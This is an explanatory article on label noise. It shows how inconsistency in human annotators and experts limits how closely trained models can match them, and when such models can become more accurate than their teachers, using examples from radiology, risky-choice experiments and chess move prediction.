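# Noisy experts and noisy labels: how inconsistency in human decisions limits the models trained on them

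## What does it mean for a human teacher to be noisy?

In supervised learning, a machine-learning model learns from cases that already have an answer, or label: scans with a diagnosis, comments marked as offensive or harmless, loan applications that an officer approved or refused. It then generalises to unlabelled cases. People usually supply the labels. They make mistakes, and the same person may decide the same case differently on a different day, so a label is often neither correct nor the person's settled opinion, though the textbook account assumes it is at least one of these. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) showed paid online annotators the same texts two weeks apart. The annotators changed about a quarter of their answers, though earlier annotators had already disagreed about these texts.

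Researchers call wrong labels "label noise." Some noise prevents a model from learning what its users want, and some only means that the model needs more labels to learn it. Under some conditions, a model can average the noise away and outperform the person it learned from. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms. A model's teacher is the person, group or other model that supplies its labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. A teacher who is a skilled person, such as a radiologist, can also be called an expert.

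### A teacher as a set of probabilities

A radiologist who saw the same borderline scan a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier viewings, might call it suspicious seventy times and clear thirty times. Her judgment of that scan is a probability distribution, 0.7 for "suspicious" and 0.3 for "clear", rather than a single answer. Every other scan has its own distribution, perhaps 0.99 and 0.01 for an obvious one. The usual notation is p(y | x), the probability of outcome y given case x. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses it for any outcome that the description of the case does not fully determine. Each label in the training data is one draw from the teacher's distribution for that case.

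The teacher's most frequent decision is the answer with the highest probability, here "yes". Self-consistency is the chance that two separate draws match. For the borderline scan, two "yes" answers have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and two "no" answers 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so self-consistency is 0.58. A radiologist who answers "yes" 70% of the time will therefore contradict herself on 42% of repeat viewings. This assumes the two viewings are independent. Remembering the earlier answer would raise self-consistency, which is why Abercrombie and colleagues left two weeks between their rounds.

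### Errors that recur and errors that do not

Suppose now that each case has a correct answer. A random (or stochastic) error is one that may not recur when the same teacher sees the same case again. A systematic error is one that the teacher repeats whenever the same kind of case comes up.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate the difference between systematic and random error with annotators who check factual claims. One who lacks medical knowledge makes a systematic error by marking as false, in both rounds, the correct claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The error is random when an annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim in a later round because of fatigue or distraction.

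Their model, borrowed from the statistics of surveys and psychological tests, treats the error of annotator i on item j in round t as the sum β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt. Here β_j is the difficulty of the item, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendencies and σ_ijt is the effect of passing circumstances. The sum is on a hidden scale, and a further function converts it into the probability of a correct label. When they fitted the model to a language task with 500 items, they found variation from all three sources, with standard deviations of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds. The figure for annotators is rough because there were only four of them.

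A hard case can cause either kind of error. The teacher may give the same wrong answer every time or may answer almost at random.

A group of annotators treated as one teacher can also be noisy, even if each person in it is consistent. If a company divides its labelling among fifty people and discards their names, the same comment may go to a strict annotator today and a lenient one tomorrow. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) offers a way to measure this by splitting the uncertainty in a set of ratings into the part that goes away once the rater's values are known and the part that remains.

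### Noise rates and noise models

Theorists usually model noisy labels as true labels with errors added. The noise rate, written η, is the probability that a label is wrong. The main models differ in what η can depend on, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines them for yes/no labels.

Under random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, every label flips with the same probability η. The theory requires η to be below one half, because at one half a label holds no information about the truth.

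Many people err more in one direction than in the other. A cautious doctor rarely misses a tumour but often raises a false alarm. This is class-conditional noise, in which the error rate depends on the true class. The rate η₋ is the share of true "no" cases labelled "yes", and η₊ is the share of true "yes" cases labelled "no". The usual condition is η₋ + η₊ < 1, which means that a "yes" label must be more likely on a true "yes" than on a true "no". One rate can exceed one half. The doctor can raise a false alarm on 60% of healthy patients, provided that she misses fewer than 40% of the tumours. With more than two classes, the rates form a table of how often people mistake each class for another. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as the typical setting, since annotators confuse classes that look alike.

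Under class-conditional noise, all tumours are equally likely to be missed. Difficulty-dependent noise instead has an error probability, η(x), that varies with the case x and is higher for harder cases. Much of the literature uses the broader term "instance-dependent noise", which covers error rates that vary with anything about the case. Diagnosis from medical images is the standard example.

Without some limit on η(x), the labels could be arbitrarily misleading. The Massart condition requires a bound η_b on the error probability such that η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every case x. Diochnos motivates it with human experts who find some cases harder to label than others. A teacher who errs 1% of the time on each easy case and 45% of the time on each hard one satisfies it. The condition guarantees that the teacher's most frequent decision on each case is correct, even though any single answer may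 be wrong.

Tsybakov noise is looser than Massart noise because it lets η(x) come arbitrarily close to one half, as long as such cases are rare. In one common form, the share of cases with η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t must not exceed A·t^(α/(1−α)), where A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1, so the permitted share shrinks as t approaches zero. As *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) explains, random classification noise is Massart noise with a constant rate, and Massart noise is a special case of Tsybakov noise.

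These definitions fit human teachers imperfectly. They assume that, given the case, each flip is independent of the others, but a tired annotator's errors may cluster in one afternoon's work. They also exclude a teacher with a consistent misconception, because η(x) = 1 on the cases that teacher always gets wrong, which violates the Massart condition.

The term noise "not at random" can also cause confusion because researchers define it differently. In Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen's taxonomy, it includes chance errors whose probability depends on the features of the case. Diochnos reserves it for false labels chosen by an adversary. A doctor who is merely worse on hard scans fits the first definition but not the second.

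### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot remove

A student faces aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as more arrives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but learning more, for example from a dictionary, can settle only the meaning of the word.

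For a student model predicting the teacher's next label, the teacher's random errors are a source of aleatoric uncertainty. After ten thousand scans, the student may have learned almost exactly that the radiologist calls this sort of scan suspicious seven times in ten, but it still cannot predict the next call with certainty. Uncertainty about whether the rate is seven in ten or five in ten is epistemic, and more scans reduce it.

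The words "of the same kind" matter in that definition because measuring additional features of each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty (*JUCAL*, 2026). For example, a record of how many hours the radiologist had been on shift might account for some of her lapses. Repeated labels allow one to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends them alongside crowdsourcing. However, repeated labels from one person measure that person's randomness, while labels from a crowd mix it with lasting differences between people.

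Uncertainty about the label also differs from uncertainty about the truth. The evidence that a scan shows a tumour can be overwhelming, yet it may be unclear whether a tired radiologist will report it. A teacher who always makes the same mistake on one kind of case creates no aleatoric uncertainty, because anyone who recognises that kind of case can predict the teacher's wrong label with confidence.

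The two definitions are harder to apply to a trained model than to a teacher whose probabilities are known. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed one case down to two hypotheses: the answer is always "yes", or it is always "no". Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree would put it at its maximum, while those who count the remaining hypotheses would put it close to its minimum. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which numerical estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to the use of two words for more than two quantities.

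### When disagreement is not error

Every case so far has had one correct answer, but that is doubtful for much work with language. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators, which arise because the case is ambiguous or subjective or because several answers are right. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention. In one of her examples, somebody asks whether everything is all right and is told, "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators can reasonably differ on whether that means yes or no, and a majority vote would record one reading as the truth and the other as noise.

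Chew and colleagues account for consistent disagreement between annotators by giving each one their own true answer, which combines a shared interpretation of the case with a stable personal deviation from it. If one annotator marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive in both rounds and another marks it as inoffensive in both, neither has made a mistake.

Separating such differences from mistakes takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), the dataset behind the four-annotator analysis above, annotators judged how one sentence bears on another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they assessed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were, and identified errors of their own on 188 of the 500 items. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error compared with other items when they measured error against the consensus label,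 but only 0.68 times the odds when they measured it against each annotator's own later verdict. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotation patterns themselves to identify ambiguous items. The reversal still indicates that people tended to stand by readings that counted as errors under the consensus measure.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed self-consistency as an easier way to tell differences of opinion from ambiguous or difficult cases, but their own test did not support the idea. They reasoned that people who are steady but disagree with one another probably hold different views, whereas if people also contradict themselves, the case is probably ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers labelled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they had trouble agreeing on the labels, and the labels did not explain the patterns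 of agreement (p = 0.26). The test was small, with 16 annotators and 50 texts per task. For now, a self-consistency score measures how random a teacher is but does not show whether the less frequent answers are wrong.

### Two teachers and two yardsticks

An invented example shows the difference between random and systematic error. Two teachers make yes/no decisions on 100 equally common kinds of case, and every case has one correct answer. The random teacher is right with probability 0.8 on every case. The fixed-error teacher is always right on 80 of the kinds and always wrong on the other 20.

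An inspector who checked a large stack of decisions would find either teacher 80% accurate, but could tell them apart by submitting cases twice. The random teacher's two answers match when both are right, with probability 0.8² = 0.64, or both are wrong, with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so this teacher's self-consistency is 68%. The fixed-error teacher's self-consistency is 100%. In learning theory, the random teacher produces random classification noise with η = 0.2, while the fixed-error teacher violates the Massart condition on 20 kinds of case.

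The two teachers are also the extremes of a range. Among yes/no teachers who are 80% accurate and whose repeated answers are independent, the random teacher is the least self-consistent, because concentrating the errors on some cases makes two answers to the same case more likely to match. A teacher who errs 5% of the time on half the kinds of case and 35% on the other half gives the same answer twice 72.5% of the time. Difficulty-dependent noise falls between the two extremes in this way.

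A student of such a teacher can be judged by its agreement with the teacher, which is how often its output matches the teacher's decision on new cases, or by its accuracy against the truth, which is how often its output is correct, whatever the teacher decided. Diochnos makes the same distinction between a model's "disagreement rate" with a possibly faulty source of labels and its "risk", the error rate on honest labels. In his definition of learning under noise, the model is trained on labels from the faulty source and tested on labels from the honest one.

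Noise affects a student's agreement with its teacher and its accuracy differently. Nobody can predict the random teacher's mistakes, so they limit how often any student can match that teacher, but they don't necessarily limit the student's accuracy to the same level. A perfect copy of the fixed-error teacher would score 100% on agreement and 80% on accuracy. A firm that wants to reproduce its underwriters' habits will look at agreement, while a hospital that wants to find tumours should look at accuracy.

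Accuracy is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing the truth. The common substitute is a set of "gold-standard" labels, produced by careful annotators under detailed guidelines. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that even these labels may contain errors and inconsistencies. A score against them therefore measures agreement with another, more careful teacher. A biopsy result or a loan's repayment record is usually closer to the truth than a second opinion.

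## How closely can a model match an inconsistent expert?

A student usually gives one answer per case, while the teacher's answer to that case depends partly on chance. If the student outputs "yes", the two agree with probability p(yes | x), and if it outputs "no", they agree with probability p(no | x). The student does best by choosing the more probable answer, which is the teacher's most frequent decision. The highest agreement any student can expect is therefore the average of that answer's probability over all cases:

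ceiling on agreement = average over x of max_y p(y | x)

The random teacher in the invented example is right with probability 0.8 on every case, so the ceiling on a student's agreement with this teacher is 80%. A bigger model or more labels cannot raise it. A student that reached the ceiling would always be right, because this teacher's most frequent decision is always correct, but it would still disagree with the teacher on one case in five. The fixed-error teacher never varies, so a student could agree with that teacher 100% of the time.

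Copying the teacher's randomness lowers agreement by 12 points. A student that answered each case by drawing from the random teacher's distribution would match the teacher only 68% of the time, the same rate at which the teacher's repeat answers match each other. Someone who wants a realistic simulation of people may still prefer this student.

With more than two possible answers, the ceiling can fall below one half. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, analysed sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 100 annotators. In one pair, the first sentence calls tourist offices potentially very helpful, and the second calls some of them very unhelpful. 25 annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 chose neither. A model predicting a randomly chosen annotator's label would be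 right at most 49% of the time, and one that sampled its answers from the annotators' distribution would be right 37% of the time. These pairs are harder than usual, because the dataset's creators chose pairs on which annotators had already disagreed.

### The floor on log loss

Many models output a probability for each answer, and developers often score them by log loss. The loss on one case is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the student gave to the answer the teacher then chose. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. If the teacher's probabilities for a case are p(y) and the student's are q(y), the expected loss is

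−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's decision, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), and measures how unpredictable that decision is. KL(p‖q) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they are identical. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the average of H(p) over cases, known as the conditional entropy.

For the random teacher this floor is 0.72 bits per case (about 0.50 in the natural logarithms that most machine-learning software uses). A student reaches it by assigning 80% probability to the right answer. A student that assigned 99% would still agree with the teacher 80% of the time, but its log loss would be 1.34 bits, because it would assign only 1% to the teacher's answer in the roughly one in five cases where the teacher is wrong. Agreement depends only on which answer the student ranks first, while log loss also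 depends on how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The annotators' answers for Choi's tourist-office pair have an entropy of 1.510 bits. A student that gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have an expected log loss of 1.585 bits, so even perfect knowledge of the annotators' probabilities would reduce its loss by only 0.075 bits.

### Asking the expert twice

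The ceiling depends on probabilities that nobody can observe directly, but repeat labels narrow it down. For a yes/no decision, let m be the probability of the teacher's most frequent answer to one case, so m ≥ 1/2. If the teacher answers that case twice and the answers are independent, the probability that they match, called self-consistency, is s = m² + (1 − m)². Solving for m gives m = (1 + √(2s − 1))/2.

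If every case were equally noisy, that would be the ceiling. Real cases differ, and because the square-root curve flattens as it rises, applying the formula to the average self-consistency gives a value at least as high as the average of m. It is therefore an upper limit. The average self-consistency is a lower limit, because m² + (1 − m)² can never exceed m when m is at least one half. Writing s for the average over cases,

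s ≤ ceiling on agreement ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1))/2

A teacher with a self-consistency of 68% has a ceiling between 68% and 80%. The random teacher is at the top of this range. A teacher who is perfectly consistent on 36% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 64% is at the bottom. A student can match that teacher on all of the first group and half of the second, for a total of 68%.

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed two medical datasets that included repeat decisions. In the first, 102 radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests after a mammogram. Three to nine months later they read a second set that, unknown to them, contained some of the same images. The median radiologist changed 21% of the repeated decisions. In the second dataset, 13 physicians read 300 X-rays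 of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and typically changed 13% of their diagnoses. For a model of the median radiologist, who was 79% self-consistent, the ceiling on agreement with that radiologist is between 79% and 88%. For the spine images, the ceiling is between 87% and 93%.

The real ceilings are probably below the upper limits, because the inconsistency was uneven. Litvinova and colleagues found that experts changed their minds most often on images their colleagues had disagreed about, and that the rate of changed minds varied much more between images than between experts. Experts were also fairly consistent on mammograms that most of them misread. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the 21% doesn't measure how consistently radiologists spot tumours.

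The weakest assumption is that an expert's two rounds of answers are independent. Remembering her earlier answers raises the estimated ceiling, while learning between rounds lowers it. For example, if she adopts a new rule between rounds and applies it without exception, she will contradict herself on every case the rule affects, even though a model could predict either round perfectly. This may have happened to some extent with the spine images, since the physicians' second diagnoses were substantially more accurate than their first.

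More labels per case make it possible to estimate the ceiling. For yes/no decisions, the lowest possible error rate is the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over all cases. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates this average from "soft labels", which are probabilities in place of single answers. Good probabilities are hard to get. If someone asked the random teacher about each case three times and treated the vote shares as probabilities, the majority answer would have an average share of 84%, so the ceiling would look four points too high. With one label per case, it would look like 100%. Soft labels can also make the ceiling look too low. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that using them uncorrected can give an unreasonably high estimate of the lowest possible error.

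When many people each judge the same cases once, psychologists estimate a "noise ceiling" for models that make the same prediction for everyone. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), researchers predicted each participant's similarity rankings from the group average. Including the participant's own answers in the average gives an upper bound on how well the best such model could do, and leaving them out gives a lower bound.

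### What κ measures

Most repeat-label studies report Cohen's kappa, written κ, alongside or instead of raw agreement. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of "yes" and "no". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

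If half of the true answers are "yes", p_e is 0.5 and the random teacher's self-consistency of 68% gives a κ of 0.36. If only 5% of the true answers are "yes", the teacher outputs "yes" on 23% of cases and p_e is about 0.65. Self-consistency is still 68%, but κ drops to 0.10.

Real annotation shows the same effect. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators applied a two-way label to Danish items. Their pairwise agreement was 89%, but a version of κ for several annotators was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. A measure less sensitive to lopsided labels gave 0.88. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) recommends also reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreement. Converting κ into a ceiling on a model's agreement with an expert requires knowing how common each answer is.

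When a person gives the two answers equally often, their self-consistency κ is 2s − 1, and the bounds above imply that the best model's κ lies between the person's κ and its square root. For example, a person with a κ of 0.25 gives the same answer on 62.5% of repeats, and a perfect model of that person could reach a κ of up to 0.50, or 75% agreement.

### Do models that beat self-consistency overfit?

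The best-known argument that such results are suspicious comes from *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2020), in which students in Kanpur chose between safer and riskier gambles with matched expected values. In one experiment, 58 participants read the payoffs and probabilities. In another, 47 learned about them by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes. Everyone faced 60 problems over three weeks and saw 30 of them a second time, at least a week after the first.

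For described gambles, the median κ between a participant's first and second answers was only 0.25. Sifar and Srivastava's follow-up, *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning* (2021), compares this with results from an earlier prediction tournament, in which teams fitted models to one set of choices and tried to predict choices on new problems. The tournament's baseline was cumulative prospect theory, a standard model from behavioural economics in which people weight payoffs by distorted probabilities. The correlations below are between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing the risky option, and the last column is the percentage of problems on which the predicted and actual majority choices matched.

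| Predictor and choices predicted | Correlation | κ | Same majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpur participants' week 2 answers, predicting week 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 85% |
| Kanpur participants' week 3 answers, predicting week 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Baseline model, Kanpur participants' first answers | 0.69 | 0.23 | 81% |
| Baseline model, tournament problems used for fitting | 0.85 | 0.43 | 95% |
| Baseline model, tournament's competition problems | 0.86 | 0.51 | 93% |

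The tournament's winning model had even higher correlations, 0.92 and 0.94. Sifar and Srivastava found it odd that models could predict people better than people's own earlier choices did. They thought the most likely explanation was overfitting, meaning that developers had tuned the models to chance patterns in the tournament data that would not recur elsewhere.

A model can agree with an expert more often than the expert agrees with themselves, even without overfitting. The best student of the random teacher agrees with that teacher 80% of the time, while the teacher's own repeats agree only 68% of the time, because both repeats vary by chance and the student's answers don't. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two artificial annotators labelled cases at random, with the same probabilities,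 and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the annotators' κ with each other averaged 0.16, and the model's κ with them averaged about 0.35. Since the two annotators were statistically identical, the result applies equally to one annotator labelling everything twice. The model's κ is also within the range of 0.16 to 0.40 given by the square-root rule.

The same rule puts the ceiling for the Kanpur participants at a κ of up to about 0.50, if they took the risky option roughly half the time. One of the baseline's tournament scores, 0.43, is below that ceiling, and the other, 0.51, is barely above it. Both are high for a model that ignores personal tastes and makes the same prediction for everyone. But the tournament had different participants, whose self-consistency Sifar and Srivastava did not measure. They may have been more consistent or more alike.

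The correlations need a similar correction. Only about 15 people, a quarter of the participants, repeated any given problem in a given week, so chance affects both of the rates the researchers correlated. If the two rates are equally noisy, a perfect model's correlation with either of them is the square root of their correlation with each other, which gives 0.88 and 0.82. Sifar and Srivastava squared 0.78 and suggested that realistic models could explain at most about 60% of the variation, but the limit is 78% if the rates are equally noisy.

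One comparison still suggests overfitting. The Kanpur participants faced the same problems that the tournament's organisers had used to fit the baseline, and Sifar and Srivastava kept the fitted parameters. Even so, κ fell from 0.43 to 0.23 and the correlation from 0.85 to 0.69. Small samples do not explain the drop, because all 58 participants contributed a first answer to every problem. But the drop could also come from a difference between the two groups of people, and the Kanpur participants took part online and without pay. The baseline also did slightly better on the competition problems than on the ones used to fit it, whereas overfitting to particular problems would produce the opposite result. The model therefore transferred poorly to new people, but the reason is unclear.

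In the sampling experiment, by contrast, participants' κ with themselves was 0.40 in week 2 and 0.32 in week 3, higher than the 0.19 to 0.25 for that task's baseline model. Much of the inconsistency arose because participants saw different outcomes when they pressed the buttons again. When Sifar and Srivastava kept only the repeats in which the outcomes had indicated almost the same difference in value, κ rose to 0.73 and 0.78. A model given only the problem has to treat this variation as noise, but one also given the outcomes the participant saw could predict much of it.

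A ceiling estimated from repeat labels applies only to models given the same information the expert had. Richie and colleagues simulated annotators who used a second variable that was hidden from the model. When that variable mattered enough, the model's performance fell below the agreement between annotators.

The 2021 follow-up also objects that a model that agrees very closely with people varies less than they do and so explains them poorly. This is a fair criticism of a model meant to simulate behaviour, which should sample its choices, but not of one meant to predict the next choice correctly as often as possible.

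Some reported scores are too high even for the higher ceiling. Sifar and Srivastava mention systems for detecting depression with F-scores near 0.9 (the F-score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). They give the repeat reliability of the relevant diagnostic instrument as a κ of 0.47. If half the people in such a dataset had the diagnosis and the labels were only that reliable, no model could be expected to match more than about 84% of the labels, and an F-score of 0.9 would be unattainable. Either the labels in those datasets are more reliable than the instrument usually is, or the evaluation is flawed.

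### Agreement between different experts

Developers more often compare a model with the agreement between two people than with one person's agreement with themselves when labeling the same items again. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. This can fail when annotators agree with themselves more than with each other, as they did in all but one of the paper's datasets. Lasting differences between people lower their agreement, but a model trained on one person's labels can learn that person's habits.

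Specialists agree with one another on 82% to 88% of cases when they judge whether an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is normal. According to *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), this range does not limit models on a widely used dataset called TUAB, because one team supplied all its labels and a model can learn to reproduce that team's judgement. On a second dataset, where the researchers expected the usual disagreement to limit performance, their models approached the upper end of the range. Richie and colleagues cite 20 further systems, from six papers, that beat the agreement between annotators.

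*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues, with some merit, that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may only be learning noise in the dataset. A model cannot learn the random errors in new labels in advance, but it can match some of them by chance. If a model's expected score equals a ceiling of 80%, its score on a test set of 100 cases has a standard error of four percentage points. A developer who tries fifty versions and reports the best will therefore often report a score above the ceiling. Sifar and Srivastava raise this concern about leaderboards and propose restricting access to the test data while models are under development.

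### Predicting human chess moves

Chess provides much more data than any laboratory. The website Lichess publishes millions of games with players' ratings, and researchers have trained models on such games to predict the move a person made instead of the best move. These models learn from everyone at a given skill level, so the randomness in the moves includes differences in style between players as well as each player's own inconsistency.

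Predictions of human chess moves have improved steadily but slowly. On a common test set of about 884,000 positions from fast games, the original Maia models from 2020 predicted 51.6% of moves and their successor, Maia-2, predicted 52.0%. A later system called Allie reached 55.9%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 57.1% with Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters scored 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1%. The shrinking gains from larger models could mean that accuracy is near its ceiling, or only that this design can't be improved much further.

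The information a model receives matters at least as much as its size. A chess position is enough to determine the best move, but other things also influence which move a person plays. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained three versions of one model and tested them on 1.1 million positions from slower games. The version given only the position and the players' ratings predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the previous 20 moves raised that to 52.9%, and adding clock information raised it to 55.2%. Some of what had looked like human randomness was therefore the effect of earlier moves and time pressure. Monroe and colleagues also found that recent positions helped substantially, but looking back 31 positions was no better than looking back seven.

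Tuning a model to an individual player also helps, given enough of that player's games. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that some versions of Maia tuned to one player predict up to 65% of that player's moves. The average gain was over four points among people with at least 10,000 games, but the general model was often better for those with fewer. *Matilda* reports a similar gain of four to five points and says it requires at least 5,000 games. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), however, tuning Maia-2 to individual players improved mean accuracy by only 0.5%.

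There seems to be no published estimate of the ceiling for predicting human chess moves. Microsoft Research notes that most positions in real games occur only once, and that the same person might play a different move if they saw the position again. The repeat method therefore works only for positions that recur, which are mainly openings. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) describes one early position in which an overwhelming majority of players choose the same knight move, and others in which several continuations are about equally strong and preferences shift over the years. The ceiling must be close to 100% in the first kind of position and far lower in the second.

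Without repeat decisions, the best model's score gives a lower bound on how predictable people's decisions are. Maia-3 predicts about 57% of people's moves on the common test set, so at least that share is predictable from the information it receives. How much higher the ceiling is remains unknown, and it depends on which positions are tested. This set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, which are noisier.

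Otter's other results are also consistent with learning from inconsistent players. The human move was among its top five predictions 91% of the time, so it usually identified the plausible moves even when its top prediction was wrong. Its accuracy was 49.5% for players rated below 1100 and 57.4% for those rated between 1900 and 1999. Kumar S also found that it predicts too few blunders, as expected of any model that always outputs the most frequent decision. Blunders are still partly predictable, since the original Maia could predict the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time when a player made a terrible move.

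### Scores on noisy test labels

The test set has noisy labels too, which matters to anyone who wants accuracy against the truth and has only human labels to measure it with. Take a yes/no task in which the model is correct with probability a and each test label is wrong with probability η. A model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent,

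measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

When η, the share of labels that are wrong, is 0.1, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to eight. In general, the noise multiplies every gap by 1 − 2η. The order of the models stays the same on average, but finding the better one takes a larger test set. If η is known, subtracting it from the score and dividing by 1 − 2η gives the model's true accuracy. With three or more classes, the model and the label can be wrong in different ways, so the model's mistakes match the label less often.

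A model that shares the annotators' mistakes can score higher than one that makes none. Let c be the probability that the model and the label are both wrong on the same case. Measured accuracy is then a − η + 2c. If a model is 90% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, it scores 80% if the errors never coincide, 82% if they are independent and 100% if they always coincide. A flawless model scores 90%. On the fixed-error teacher's labels, a model that was always right would score 20 points lower than a perfect copy of the teacher.

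The three sources of error that Chew and colleagues separate affect a model's measured score differently. Passing circumstances, such as a distracted afternoon, produce errors that a model can't share. An annotator's lasting tendencies are a bigger problem if the same people label the training and test sets, because the model learns their habits and is then scored as correct for repeating them. Difficult items make the model's errors and the annotators' errors coincide more often, even if the model hasn't learned the annotators' habits. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the model and the annotators are always right on the easy half of the cases and each wrong 20% of the time, independently, on the hard half. Both have an overall error rate of 10%, but the model's measured score is 84%, compared with 82% if their errors were independent and spread evenly across all cases.

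Correcting a score requires knowing η, which can be estimated from a second set of labels under the same assumption of independence. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the observed agreement between annotators to draw conclusions about their accuracy against the truth, which can't be observed. If two annotators are equally accurate, make independent errors and agree on 82% of yes/no cases, each must be right 90% of the time, provided that they do better than chance. This is the repeat-label formula with the truth in place of the most frequent decision. It fails when annotators share mistakes. Two annotators with the same misconceptions and no random errors would agree on every case, and the formula would put η at zero.

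## Can a model become better than the noisy expert it learned from?

The random teacher is right only 80% of the time, but a student that always gives the teacher's most frequent answer can be right every time. This is called denoising, and it requires enough labels to identify the most frequent answer, but not access to the correct answers.

Denoising works on a case only if the right answer is also the teacher's most frequent one. With two possible answers, the teacher must be right more than half the time. With more answers, a teacher who is right much less often may be enough. For example, a teacher choosing among ten diagnoses who picks the right one 19% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time can train a perfect student. But a teacher who is right 45% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 55% will train a student that is always wrong.

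A denoised student can end up worse than its teacher. Suppose a doctor makes yes/no decisions about scans, 30% of which are hard. Each time she reads a scan, she has a 90% chance of being right if it is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard, so her overall accuracy is 75%. A student that outputs her most frequent decision for each scan will get every easy scan right and every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of 70%. If a teacher makes the same mistakes every time, denoising doesn't improve the student.

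An expert rarely labels the same case many times, so the model has to pool labels from similar cases. Each label shifts the model's parameters towards reproducing it. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, who found that the shifts from random wrong labels tend to cancel out while those from correct labels add up. When they added 100 noisy labels for every original one, their model still classified images with over 90% accuracy. If there are ten classes and the noisy labels are spread evenly over them, the right class gets 10.9% of all labels and each wrong class gets 9.9%, so a lead of one percentage point can be enough for the model to learn the right class. Training for too long can undo some of the benefit, because networks learn from the correct labels first and only later begin to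 fit the wrong ones.

### Goldberg's models of clinicians

Psychologists were discussing this effect in the 1960s. In one experiment, Yntema and Torgerson taught people a complicated rule for judging shapes of different sizes and colours. One participant's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones. A simple linear formula fitted to those answers reached 0.89, even though the true rule was not linear.

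The best-known test of this idea is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Goldberg considered experts such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who must estimate from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. Without good records of what happened to past callers, one can't fit a formula to the outcomes, and the only plentiful data are the psychologist's own judgements, which vary with boredom, fatigue and illness. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to those judgements instead and using it in place of the psychologist.

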